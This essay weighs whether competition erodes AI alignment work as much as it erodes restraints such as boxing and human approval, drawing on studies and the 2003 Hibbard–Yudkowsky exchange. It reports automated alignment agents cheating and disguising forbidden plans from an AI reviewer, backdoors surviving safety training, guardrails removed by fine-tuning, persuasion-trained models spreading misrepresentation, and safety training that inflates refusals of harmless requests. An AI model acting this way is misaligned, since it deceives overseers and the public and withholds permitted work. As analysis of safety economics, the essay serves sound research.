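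If aligning each model adds six months, a developer can stay just six months behind its rivals by training the next model while it aligns the last one. The lag grows if the steps have to follow one another, as they would if the developer needed each aligned model to help build the next one safely. Suppose a rival releases a new generation every 12 months, each worth twice the last, and the careful developer needs 18 months. When the careful developer releases its fourth model, the rival is releasing its sixth, and the fourth is worth 75 percent less.

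Much also depends on whether alignment gets harder as models grow. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measures this by the effort needed to bring a model of size *N* to a fixed safety target, and assumes that this effort grows as a power of *N*. If a developer's budget rises in proportion to *N*, alignment takes a shrinking share of it when the exponent is below 1 and a growing share when the exponent is above 1.

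Canale reanalysed public data on training small text classifiers to resist attacks, and found that the computing power needed to bring the attackers' success rate below 10 percent grew as model size to the power 0.60. A model ten times larger would need about four times as much. In tests on language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the exponent was 0.48 for correcting risky stated dispositions and roughly zero for correcting false answers. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, it was 0.89, but that estimate was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

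These results mildly support the reply, since recurring work that takes up a shrinking share of the budget is nearly as good as work done once. But for risky dispositions and false answers, the power rose towards 1 among the larger models, and Canale makes no claim about the most advanced systems. Canale also proves that if the effort for each kind of failure follows its own power law, the fastest-growing one eventually makes up most of the total. A developer could therefore fall behind because of one kind of failure, even if every other kind took up a shrinking share of its budget.

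Good goals can also keep costing an AI system's owner money. A customer-service system that tells callers about refunds they are owed costs its owner the refund every time. Kokotajlo worries about this in any plan where aligned AI systems compete with unaligned ones, because at least one unaligned system will cut ethical corners that the aligned systems won't. He thinks the gains may well be small, in which case they would matter only under extremely intense competition on cost and performance. That seems right for most products, since fraud usually ends up hurting a company that needs to keep its customers. It is less reassuring for markets like high-frequency trading, where tiny advantages decide who wins.

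### Removing good goals

An operator may be able to train away its system's ethical constraints if they put it at a disadvantage. Canale cites earlier experiments in which training on ten harmful examples removed the guardrails from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and others in which researchers compromised a model's safety by removing about 3 percent of its parameters, with little effect on its usefulness.

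Guardrails of this sort mostly teach a model to refuse certain requests, and deeper dispositions might be harder to remove. In a related experiment, Canale planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model meets a particular trigger, in language models of five sizes. General safety training, which did not use the trigger, failed to remove the backdoor at four of the five sizes. When Canale included the trigger in training, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove it. If good dispositions behave the same way, they might survive a lot of unrelated training, but not training by an operator who knows exactly which behaviour is costing it money.

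Still, the reply has some force here. By the time anyone could undo the alignment of a finished system, the developer has already paid for the research and accepted the delay. Dropping a restraint always saves *r*, but removing good goals would save only what they cost in use. If they cost nothing in use, competition gives no reason to remove them.

Customers are also less able than developers to remove alignment. A company that rents a model over the internet can often switch off an approval step in the settings, but it can retrain the model only if the developer allows it. So alignment that is still in place at release is probably harder to remove than a restraint. This doesn't help earlier, when the developer is deciding whether to delay the release, and the symmetry objection is mostly about that decision.

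### Copying methods between developers

If one developer works out how to align its systems and publishes the method, others can learn it. Leike argues that people should share progress on alignment freely and not compete over it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that the leading AI companies work together on safety research to avoid a race to the bottom. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, have already released the code for an AI agent that retrains language models to reduce safety failures, such as sycophancy and political bias, with minimal human help.

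Copying could make a large difference to *a*. Suppose ten developers would each have to spend $100 million to discover the same method. If one publishes it and the others can adapt it for $5 million each, their total cost falls from $1 billion to $145 million, and a developer with little money to spare might be able to afford alignment. This would help with the weakest developers, who matter most if a single dangerous system is enough for a disaster.

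But restraints are just as easy to copy. Sotala and Yampolskiy favoured ready-made confinement software, and once such a program was written, a hundred projects could use it at little extra cost.

A project can copy the software for a box instead of building it, but its AI will still be less useful inside the box. If human approval takes six minutes per job, copying the software won't shorten it. With alignment, most of the work may be in discovering the method, so copying can remove most of *a* while leaving most of *r* in place. This is the best argument for treating the two precautions differently, as long as the copied method reduces performance only slightly and works on the next generation of models.

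Being able to copy a method cheaply also gives each developer a reason not to go first. In the example above, the developer that spends $100 million on a method ends up $95 million behind each rival that copies it for $5 million, so each of the ten would rather wait for another to develop it. Cheap copying doesn't fund the original work, but public funding could solve this problem, and so could companies that want a reputation for safety.

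Other developers might not want the copy. The forum post *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* (slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe) argues that financial incentives may lead reckless companies to reject even convincing safety research. It adds that cautious companies face the same incentives, but their leaders' values partly shield them. Yet even a reckless company, like Karnofsky's greedy programmers, has no reason to refuse a method that puts it at no disadvantage. It is uncertain whether methods that work will ever meet that condition.

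### Letting AI systems do the alignment work

AI may reduce the effort that alignment work requires. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of failure in other AI models. The failures included deception, sycophancy, privacy violations and compliance with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

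The agents tackled one failure at a time. Four surveyed the research, then five more worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a training method, used it to train a small, freely available model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, looked at the score and tried again. The score measured how much of the gap between the model's original result and a perfect one the method had closed, averaged over three to five benchmarks. The researchers barred the agents from copying the behaviour of a stronger model and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. For each failure, they also kept one additional benchmark hidden from the agents.

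According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the result on the hidden benchmark. The methods the researchers chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so was partly due to luck.

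The savings are still large. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while a human researcher cost $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would therefore cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours. The $960 excludes the cost of the graphics processors.

The experiment closest to real practice used a weaker model to align a stronger one. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65 percent of the gap on the ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72 percent. If the experiment's result held for alignment in general, a delay of months would shrink to a few days, and *a* would be small enough for almost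 any developer to bear.

The result probably doesn't hold that widely. Sonnet 5 worked directly on the ten failures in the test, while Anthropic's own training has to deal with many others. The early version had also received some training on alignment-relevant data before Sonnet 5 began. The researchers did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which is a serious gap if developers keep training their models for new abilities.

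Chen and colleagues also worry that harder failures will appear only when AI systems work for days at a time, so each attempted fix will take much longer to test. They expect alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Suppose automation cuts the time to build a new system from twelve months to one, and the time to align it from six months to two. Alignment would be three times faster, but it would add 200 percent to the schedule instead of 50 percent.

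Automated work can also look finished when it isn't. Bowkis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, consider a plan in which each AI agent helps to align its successor. They argue that much alignment research consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to check, so the output could seem compelling while containing errors that neither people nor agents notice. The developer would then release a misaligned system, believing it was safe. Chen and colleagues avoided most of this problem by choosing failures that benchmarks can already measure. Where benchmarks can't measure the failures, competition would make the problem worse, because a company in a hurry has a strong reason to accept a result that looks good.

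Leike saw a different advantage in automation. An AI that does alignment research inside a company isn't competing for customers, so it can be slow and expensive. If the computing power for the research would normally come to 1 percent of the cost of developing a new system, even a performance tax of 1,000 percent would raise that share only to 11 percent. A company could keep such an AI under tight restraints for the same reason. A human check that would make a trading program too slow to compete might be acceptable in a research department, at least until slower research delays the next release.

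Chen and colleagues used restraints throughout. The operating system kept the hidden benchmarks out of the agents' reach, and a second AI had to approve the code for each method before an agent could run it. Because no person takes part in this approval, it gets faster as AI does, and the 92 percent loss in the first worked example need not apply. Automation can therefore lower *r* as well as *a*.

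The approving AI has to be trustworthy, though. A later review found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. In eight cases an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from its reviewer. The researchers caught these, but note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. An automated check is less burdensome partly because it replaces a person's judgement with that of another AI system, whose own goals need to be good. The least burdensome restraints therefore depend on some alignment work having succeeded.

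### When cheaper safety leads to greater risk

An alignment method may not make AI safer even if it barely reduces performance and everyone adopts it. Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, imagine that researchers discover how to align many AI systems with little loss of performance and tell every company and government. In this scenario, the systems in use a few years later are as risky as before.

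This happens in their model because developers choose how much risk to accept in return for performance. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system with a performance of 100 carries a 10 percent risk of disaster. A breakthrough cuts the risk at that level to 5 percent, but it also lets a developer reach a performance of 130 at the old risk of 10 percent. If its rivals move to 130, it has to follow or lose its customers. Once they have all moved, the risk is back at 10 percent, even though everyone uses the new method.

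Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* compares developers who take more risks when safety improves to cyclists who ride less carefully because they are wearing helmets. The extra risk usually cancels only part of the safety benefit, but when developers compete, it can cancel all of it.

The effect of a safety improvement depends on how cautious developers were to begin with. Reckless developers may already be running their systems at the highest performance they can practically reach. They can't turn extra safety into extra performance, so any improvement reduces the risk. More cautious developers can still speed up, and a small improvement may encourage them to do so. The total risk begins to fall only when safety becomes so easy to achieve that they too reach the limit. In rare cases the improvement leaves the world in more danger than before, but Modeling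 Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because it requires two restrictive assumptions, one about exactly how the winner of the race is determined.

Shared alignment methods would therefore do the most good if reckless companies used them, but the forum post on p(doom) predicts that these are the companies that will reject them. The model also assumes that the limit on performance is fixed. If alignment research helps developers build more capable systems, it gives them more room to take risks, though Modeling Cooperation expects this effect to be weaker among reckless developers than among cautious ones.

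In Gan's more recent model, companies partly offset improvements in safety research by racing faster. The model assumes three companies racing towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If safety research becomes 25 percent more productive and no company changes speed, that chance falls to 63 percent. But the companies respond by raising the share of their computing power they spend on making AI more capable from 50 to 61 percent, so the chance falls only to 66 percent. Across the larger improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled 26 to 34 percent of the reduction in risk. All the inputs are illustrative, and the 75 percent comes from a scenario, not from data.

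These models count against the reply because they apply even if *a* is tiny and the developer incurs it only once. If *a* ≤ *t*, a developer can use an alignment method, but it may still trade the resulting safety for speed. Better restraints would create the same temptation, since a company with excellent containment might run a system it would otherwise have considered too dangerous to build.

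## The reply that customers want aligned systems

A chatbot that ignores instructions, invents facts or insults people is hard to sell. Alignment work that fixes these faults makes the product more valuable, so a company may do it even if it has no interest in safety. Defenders of the loosening argument can therefore reply that competition erodes restraints because they make AI less useful, but rewards alignment because it makes AI more useful.

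The reply is that the alignment tax, *a*, is below zero for at least some alignment work. The condition *a* ≤ *t* would then hold however strong the competition, since even a developer that tolerates no extra costs can afford work that pays for itself.

### Alignment that pays for itself

Some people who work on alignment call this a negative alignment tax. The best case they imagine is a technique that removes the risk of catastrophe and improves performance so much that every developer has to adopt it to keep up. Nobody has found such a technique. Their main existing example of a negative tax is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training on human comparisons of answers that Leike's team used to align GPT-3. The leading AI companies all adopted it, probably more because it improved their products than because they feared a catastrophe.

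A related idea is the alignment windfall, an investment that a company expects to help align powerful future AI and also to raise its profits within 3 to 12 months. Elicit, an AI assistant for researchers, is a possible example. It splits a task such as a literature review into small steps that a person can check. Its customers stake their reputations on the results, so they want to see how it reached them. Safety researchers want the same transparency for their own reasons.

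A company can only pursue opportunities it knows about. Startups tend to plan a month or two ahead, and a startup that discovers a profitable method has a reason to keep it secret. So even if aligning AI would pay, companies might be slow to find out how.

Yudkowsky's (2001) discussion of commercial AI in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* is closer to the symmetry objection than to this reply. He expected a non-profit to have more freedom than a company to add ethical safeguards long before an AI needed them, and thought commercial researchers might have little say over how much time and money went into Friendliness. He recommended that companies that seriously expected their AI to surpass humans eventually build each structural safeguard one stage before it became necessary, and implement the 10 percent of the moral content that would provide 90 percent of the benefit.

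Yudkowsky also thought that businesses might not want too much conscience in their tools. His example was a data-mining system that argues with the chief executive that layoffs might be unfriendly. Such a customer would object to the system's good conduct even if it were free.

### InstructGPT

The best historical evidence for the reply is InstructGPT, which OpenAI researchers made by retraining GPT-3 (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on web pages, which is different from doing what a user asks. When the researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced a list of further story assignments, while InstructGPT started telling the story.

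The 40 contractors who supplied the human feedback also judged the finished InstructGPT model, using prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples to guide it. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

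The final training run for the largest model took less than 2 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-3, though this leaves out the contractors' wages and the researchers' time. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, investing more in aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones.

RLHF also made the model worse at two reading comprehension tests, a common-sense test, and French-to-English translation. The researchers reduced these losses by mixing some of GPT-3's original word-prediction training into the new training. This raised the common-sense score above GPT-3's, and the contractors liked the answers as much as before, but the model still lagged behind GPT-3 on reading comprehension and translation. These losses probably mattered little to OpenAI's customers, because classification and question answering made up only about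 18 percent of their use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57 percent.

The people who preferred InstructGPT were contractors following OpenAI's instructions, not customers spending their own money, but the result is strong enough that customers very likely agreed with them. A bigger problem for the reply is that the alignment the contractors rewarded made InstructGPT better at doing what people asked. When a prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25 percent less toxic text than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when a prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. Alignment in the loosening argument's sense also requires a system to behave well when nobody asks it to, or when its user doesn't want it to.

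### The merely helpful rival

The comparison with GPT-3 also makes alignment look more profitable than it is, because a competitor doesn't have to sell a raw model. It can use RLHF to make its model helpful without training it to refuse harmful requests. Critics of the negative alignment tax made this objection on the forum LessWrong. They doubted that a model would become less capable if its trainers rewarded helpfulness but not harmlessness. The model might well become more useful, since users often complain about refusals.

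Suppose customers value a raw model at 100, a helpful model at 150, and a helpful model that also refuses harmful requests at 145. The model that refuses has an alignment tax of −45 percent relative to the raw model, but a positive tax of about 3 percent relative to the helpful model that doesn't refuse. Competition depends on the second figure, because the helpful model that doesn't refuse is its real rival.

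Harmlessness has some commercial value. Nathan Labenz, a volunteer who tested an early GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained only to be helpful, found it completely amoral. At one point, its suggestions for slowing AI progress included targeted assassination. No large company wants press coverage like that, so some refusals are in a company's commercial interest because they prevent scandals. But a company that trains its models to refuse only what would embarrass it will stop well short of what safety requires.

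Some alignment work may also be a burden even though it improves the product. A developer loses ground by spending money on alignment if it could gain more by spending the same money on a larger model. In 2022, OpenAI could serve its customers better by investing in alignment than in a larger model, but that may not last once developers have made the easy improvements.

An alignment tax that is negative on average would not be enough to make systems safe. Nine of ten alignment methods might raise profits while the tenth delays the product by a year. If a powerful system is dangerous without the tenth, a company in a race would adopt the other nine and still release a dangerous system.

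### The safety tax in reasoning models

Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which makes them better at mathematics and programming. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers could train such models to refuse harmful requests without damaging their reasoning. They further trained s1.1-32B, a freely available model, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. They used two sets of responses: DirectRefusal, which contained a short fixed thought and a refusal, and SafeChain, which contained long chains of reasoning. They then measured the model's accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 new questions.

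| Version of the model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training and SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After reasoning training and DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. Almost no company would tolerate that loss. The lost performance was also nearly the whole burden, since the DirectRefusal training took only about ten minutes on eight processors. The second row weakens the reply in a different way, because the training that made the model more valuable also made it more harmful.

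Some of the harm was minor, and buyers and safety researchers can disagree about which behaviour is a fault. For example, one question asked for "the f word" in Spanish. The model's correct answer counted as harmful, but a student of Spanish would rightly call a refusal a defect.

Huang and colleagues used a crude method, with no mathematics in the safety training to keep the model in practice. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, did much better by mixing the two kinds of training and correcting conflicts between them. Each step of training changes the model's parameters in some direction. The researchers calculate the direction *g*ₛ that safety training calls for and the direction *g*ᵣ that reasoning training calls for. If the two conflict, so that their inner product is negative, they replace the safety direction with

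*g*ₛ − (*g*ₛ · *g*ᵣ / |*g*ᵣ|²) *g*ᵣ.

This removes only the part of the safety step that would damage reasoning. With two parameters, for example, if the safety step is (3, −1) and the reasoning step is (0, 1), the corrected safety step is (3, 0). For small steps this prevents nearly all of the damage, though small errors can add up over a long training run.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Average safety scores rose from 31 to 83, from 44 to 93, and from 66 to 94, respectively. The models lost almost no ability, except on one coding test, where the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 39.8 to 33.7. Average scores across mathematics, coding and general knowledge went from 45.9 to 47.4, from 65.5 to 64.8, and from 73.4 to 73.8. In a model with 671 billion parameters, a general knowledge score fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

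Other recent work has had similar results. *SafeSteer* (2026) used only 100 harmful examples and reports minimal losses on five capability tests across four models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added synthetic text to a model's initial training data, with a marginal effect on its general abilities. These methods mostly reduce performance by far less than the 10 percent tax that Leike thought might be prohibitive, so *a* ≤ *t* may well hold for the kind of alignment they provide.

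But the tax partly reappeared as refusals of harmless requests. Sun and colleagues measured these with questions that only sound dangerous, as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program does. One model wrongly refused 4.7 percent of them before safety training and 47.7 percent after it. Adding harmless questions to the training reduced the figure to 22.3 percent, but also lowered the average safety score from 99 to 96. Ordinary customers would see fewer refusals, because the researchers chose questions that invite mistakes. Still, the results support the critics' objection that a model can become less useful without becoming less intelligent.

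### What buyers can observe

The reply depends on customers being able to tell whether a system is aligned. A buyer can test in an afternoon whether a model follows instructions, writes working code, stays polite and refuses harmful requests. Such tests can't show how the model would behave the first time it controlled enough money or computers to no longer need its operator.

Rare failures are hard for buyers to detect, even when they know what to look for. Suppose an AI agent fails disastrously once in a million jobs, and each failure costs its owner $10 million. The expected loss is $10 per job, so a buyer who knew about the fault might pay much more for an agent without it. But a buyer who tries the agent on 1,000 jobs has a 99.9 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would need about three million trial jobs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. A company that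 has fixed the fault cannot easily prove it to customers, and a rival that hasn't can make the same claim, so competition rewards the claim whether or not it is true.

Similarly, RLHF trains a model to avoid conduct that human judges recognise as bad, but it does not discourage, and can even reward, bad conduct that they mistake for good.

Customers can also see a fault and like it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic AI's answers about 9 percent higher in quality than those of a less flattering one, and trusted it more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI and then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6 percent of them. They tended to say that it understood them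 best, but were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports contrary evidence. Participants, if anything, disliked a chatbot that was more sycophantic than the standard version. They also preferred the newer GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o, though not because it flattered them more. These results are compatible with the earlier ones if companies have already found roughly the amount of flattery that users enjoy. Competition would then discourage a company from either adding or removing flattery.

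### Training AI to win over an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) directly tested whether training a model to please people makes it behave worse. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Another AI model played an audience of 20 people with different personalities. It read two versions of each message, commented on them and chose one.

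The researchers trained the writers to produce messages like the winning ones and, in one version, also to predict what the audience would think. They then tested the writers on new material and used GPT-4o to look for misconduct. They instructed the writers to be truthful throughout. The table shows results for the version that included predicting the audience's thoughts. A win rate of 50 percent would mean the trained model did no better than the original.

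| Task and model | Win rate after training | Misconduct | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

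Misconduct increased in five of the six cases. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description gave no material, and another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. People, like the simulated shoppers, preferred the trained model's pitches. When El and Zou showed them pairs of product descriptions by the original and trained versions of Llama, people chose the trained version's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 percent.

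The effect is smaller than the paper's percentages suggest. Its abstract reports a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation on social media, but that is a rise from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of posts. The abstract also pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, though these figures come from two different training methods. And Llama's posts became more popular and more accurate at the same time, so pleasing an audience doesn't always require deceiving it.

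The oddest result is in Qwen's sales pitches, where misrepresentation rose by 40 percent in relative terms even though the model sold hardly any more than before. Some of the increase may therefore be a side effect of the training rather than something the audience rewarded.

The simulated shoppers also never receive the product. A real customer who orders a silicone case and gets a plastic one can return it and leave a bad review, so real customers would punish some of these lies. Readers would punish the invented deaths less, since few of them check a casualty figure. El and Zou add that such harms usually fall on the public rather than on the organisation that uses the AI, unless a court intervenes. The customer for a persuasive AI is the seller who buys it, not the shopper it misleads.

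Making AI more capable doesn't seem to be enough to make it aligned. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) had AI agents run competing businesses and email one another. Of their 2,583 emails, 12.6 percent were misaligned, mostly because they contained false factual claims, though the experiment wasn't designed to provoke lies. An agent's capability rank did not predict whether it would send such emails. If improving a product also improved its behavior, the more capable agents should have sent fewer of them.

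### Whether customers would pay for restraints

Customers might pay for human approval or containment, as well as for alignment, if it saves them from expensive accidents. The reply assumes that they want aligned systems but not restrained ones. If one in 10,000 of the payments that a bank's AI proposes is wrong, and each mistake costs the bank $50,000, the expected loss is $5 per payment. If a clerk can catch the mistakes for $2 per payment, the bank saves $3 per payment by keeping the clerk. The restraint cost, *r*, is then negative too, and competition favours the restraint.

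This demand for restraints may not last. If the AI becomes ten times more reliable, the expected loss drops to 50 cents and the clerk is no longer worth $2. Customers would stop paying for human checks as AI improved, even if the clerk's wages stayed the same. A cheap limit, such as a cap on daily transfers, could remain worthwhile for much longer.

A cautious buyer may also prefer to pay for a restraint, because restraints are easier to check than goals. Customers can value safety features without testing them, as Volvo showed by building its brand on crumple zones and airbags. An AI company could try to build its brand on containment in the same way.

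Direct evidence of what customers would pay for restraints on AI is scarce. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) offers a distant parallel from a simulated online market with AI agents. When sellers faced higher fees or a debt crisis, adding warrants, a form of guarantee, to their reputations almost eliminated deception. Sellers also made more profit and buyers were better off. But in a price war, deception returned to about the same level as with reputations alone. A safeguard that benefits both buyers and sellers can evidently still fail when competition is mostly about price.

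This makes competition's effects on alignment and restraints largely similar again, though not identical. If a failure is frequent and expensive for the buyer, competition can support both. If it is rare and hard to test for, customers will probably pay too little for either, but they can at least check that a restraint is in place. Alignment keeps one commercial advantage because it can make a system better at its work. A restraint is worth no more to its buyer than the losses it prevents, while a model that does what people want can be put to new uses and sold to new customers. InstructGPT is good evidence for that advantage, but only for the helpfulness that customers notice.

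Neither restraints nor alignment sells well when the losses fall on other people. A trading firm may pay for a human check that prevents a $440 million mistake in its own accounts. It has much less reason to pay for stronger containment, or for an AI with good goals, if either would mainly protect strangers whose computers the AI might otherwise break into.

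## The reply that only the first project needs aligned goals

Some people who want to rely on an AI's goals expect one project to end the competition over AI by building a system powerful enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. On their view, alignment work has to survive competition only in that project, and only until it wins. But restraints have to survive in every project for as long as people can build AI, which is why Sotala said boxing would be enough only if everyone used it.

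The difference could be very large. If ten developers each have a 5 percent chance per year of dropping a vital restraint, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten keep it for 20 years is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about one in 28,500. A one in five chance that a careful project finishes first with an aligned system would be much better.

The reply also changes the problem posed by the near-bankrupt developer that can't afford alignment. If the first aligned system can contain whatever that developer builds, *a* ≤ *t* has to hold only for the winner. But a developer that skips alignment saves time and is therefore more likely to win.

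### The exchange of 2003

The disagreement behind this reply dates to an email exchange in May 2003. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) accused the Singularity Institute of ignoring politics. Yudkowsky had written that any regulations Congress enforced would probably be unworkable. He relied instead on the assumption that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, and that those researchers would be the most likely to solve the problems of Friendly AI.

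Hibbard, who worked at the University of Wisconsin, answered that the AIs' values would be chosen by whoever owned the computers, not by the researchers. The most powerful AIs would run on computers worth five billion dollars. Individuals might have the breakthrough ideas, but wealthy organisations would hire those people, buy their work or read it in the public domain. Governments might seize it, as they had done with cryptography research in the 1970s. Corporations would choose profit, and governments political and military power. Hibbard thought only regulation, backed by a strong public movement and an agency to monitor development, could make them protect everyone's interests.

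Hibbard's objection goes further than Karnofsky's later one. Karnofsky's greedy programmer skips Friendliness because the work is slow. Hibbard's corporation might do the technical work carefully and still give its AI bad goals on purpose, so the problem would remain even if the alignment tax were zero.

Yudkowsky answered the next day, in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003). He thought the danger was error rather than conflict of interest, since few people want to destroy the world but many could do it by accident. In his view, the hard part was making an AI that reliably has any chosen set of values. Someone who could do that could also give it values that represent humanity as a whole, and he found it hard to believe that such a person would settle for anything as "small and mean" as profit. Anyone else who tried to build a profit-seeking AI would lose control of it, so people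 who fought over an AI's values would only be fighting over "who gets to commit suicide".

The point about error is stronger than the point about motives. A company that can't control its AI gains nothing by choosing selfish goals for it. But Yudkowsky gives no evidence that people skilled enough to align an AI would also be generous, and many brilliant people have worked on weapons.

He then listed six assumptions he saw in Hibbard's argument and rejected all of them, including that an AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, that everyone has much the same theory of AI, and that government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe. The most important assumption for the effect of competition was that there would be no rapid self-improvement and no "first" AI. Everyone's technology would then improve at roughly the same rate, and AIs would enter society gradually.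 Yudkowsky worried about an AI that improves itself so quickly that it leaves everything else behind. If AI did not turn out that way, he wrote, he might "write it off as ordinary politics".

The first project's task is harder if he was right about two other things. He thought that people with enough computing power might build an AI by brute force, without understanding it, but that nobody could achieve Friendliness that way. A careless project with enough computing power therefore has a shortcut that a careful one lacks. He also thought that a young Friendly AI shouldn't act in the real world, so even a project with the right goals would have to restrain its AI for part of the race.

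In an email of 23 May that Hibbard quotes, Ben Goertzel traced the dispute to how fast each side expected AI to develop. In a hard takeoff, a radical design insight lets one system improve itself very quickly. In a soft takeoff, people approach true AI gradually and have time for regulation and careful peer review. Goertzel thought much of what the Singularity Institute said applied to a hard takeoff, and Hibbard's proposals to a soft one. He expected something "semi-hard", which he did not find very reassuring.

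Hibbard accepted that timing was important. He expected machine intelligence to eventually increase very quickly, but only years or decades after the first intelligent machines, partly because a machine would need long experience to learn good judgement. If the increase were too fast for governments to react, regulation would be too late anyway.

He also considered the objection that regulation would slow the projects that obeyed it and let an outlaw project finish first. He replied that having to hide their computers and staff would slow outlaws, while the US government could fund a safe AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. For countries that didn't regulate AI, he hoped the richer democracies would reach a safe outcome before anyone else reached an unsafe one. So Hibbard's plan also depended partly on the right project finishing first, though he wanted a democratic government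 to oversee it.

### Local and majoritarian strategies

Five years later, in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A single group can carry out a local strategy. A majoritarian strategy works if most people follow it. A unanimous strategy fails as soon as one person defects, and Yudkowsky considered such strategies impossible. He generally preferred local ones, because raising a hundred million dollars is hard but vastly easier than achieving global political change.

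In Yudkowsky's view, the technology determines which strategy can work, and people can't change that. If a single unfriendly AI can't do catastrophic damage, it is enough for most AIs to be Friendly. Researchers could copy one another's successes, and laws could require them to publish their Friendliness strategies or penalise them when their AIs cause harm. A local strategy is possible if there is a first-mover effect, meaning that the future depends mainly on whichever mind first crosses some threshold of intelligence. He compared this to human evolution, in which our ancestors were only slightly ahead of the ancestors of chimpanzees, but humans ended up with all the technology.

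He used the same scheme to reject one kind of restraint, in which cautious developers build AIs that never increase their abilities past a fixed point. He argued that if these capped AIs can neither defeat uncapped ones nor prevent people from building them, they will make no difference, because people will go on making AIs until somebody makes a superintelligence. By contrast, he thought people need to get Friendly AI right only "in one place and one time".

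This is the best case for treating goals and restraints differently, but the next step in his argument involves competition again. Someone has to get Friendly AI right on the first try, before anyone else builds an AI to a lower standard. The lower standard saves those competitors time, and the symmetry objection is about that advantage.

Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely, though he declined to give precise odds. He thought it safer to prepare for them even if they were uncertain. He reasoned that a plan made for slow progress would fail catastrophically if there were a first mover, while people who had prepared for a first mover could switch to making most AIs Friendly if no jump came. But after that switch, alignment would have to survive in most projects instead of one, so the reply would no longer give aligned goals any advantage over restraints.

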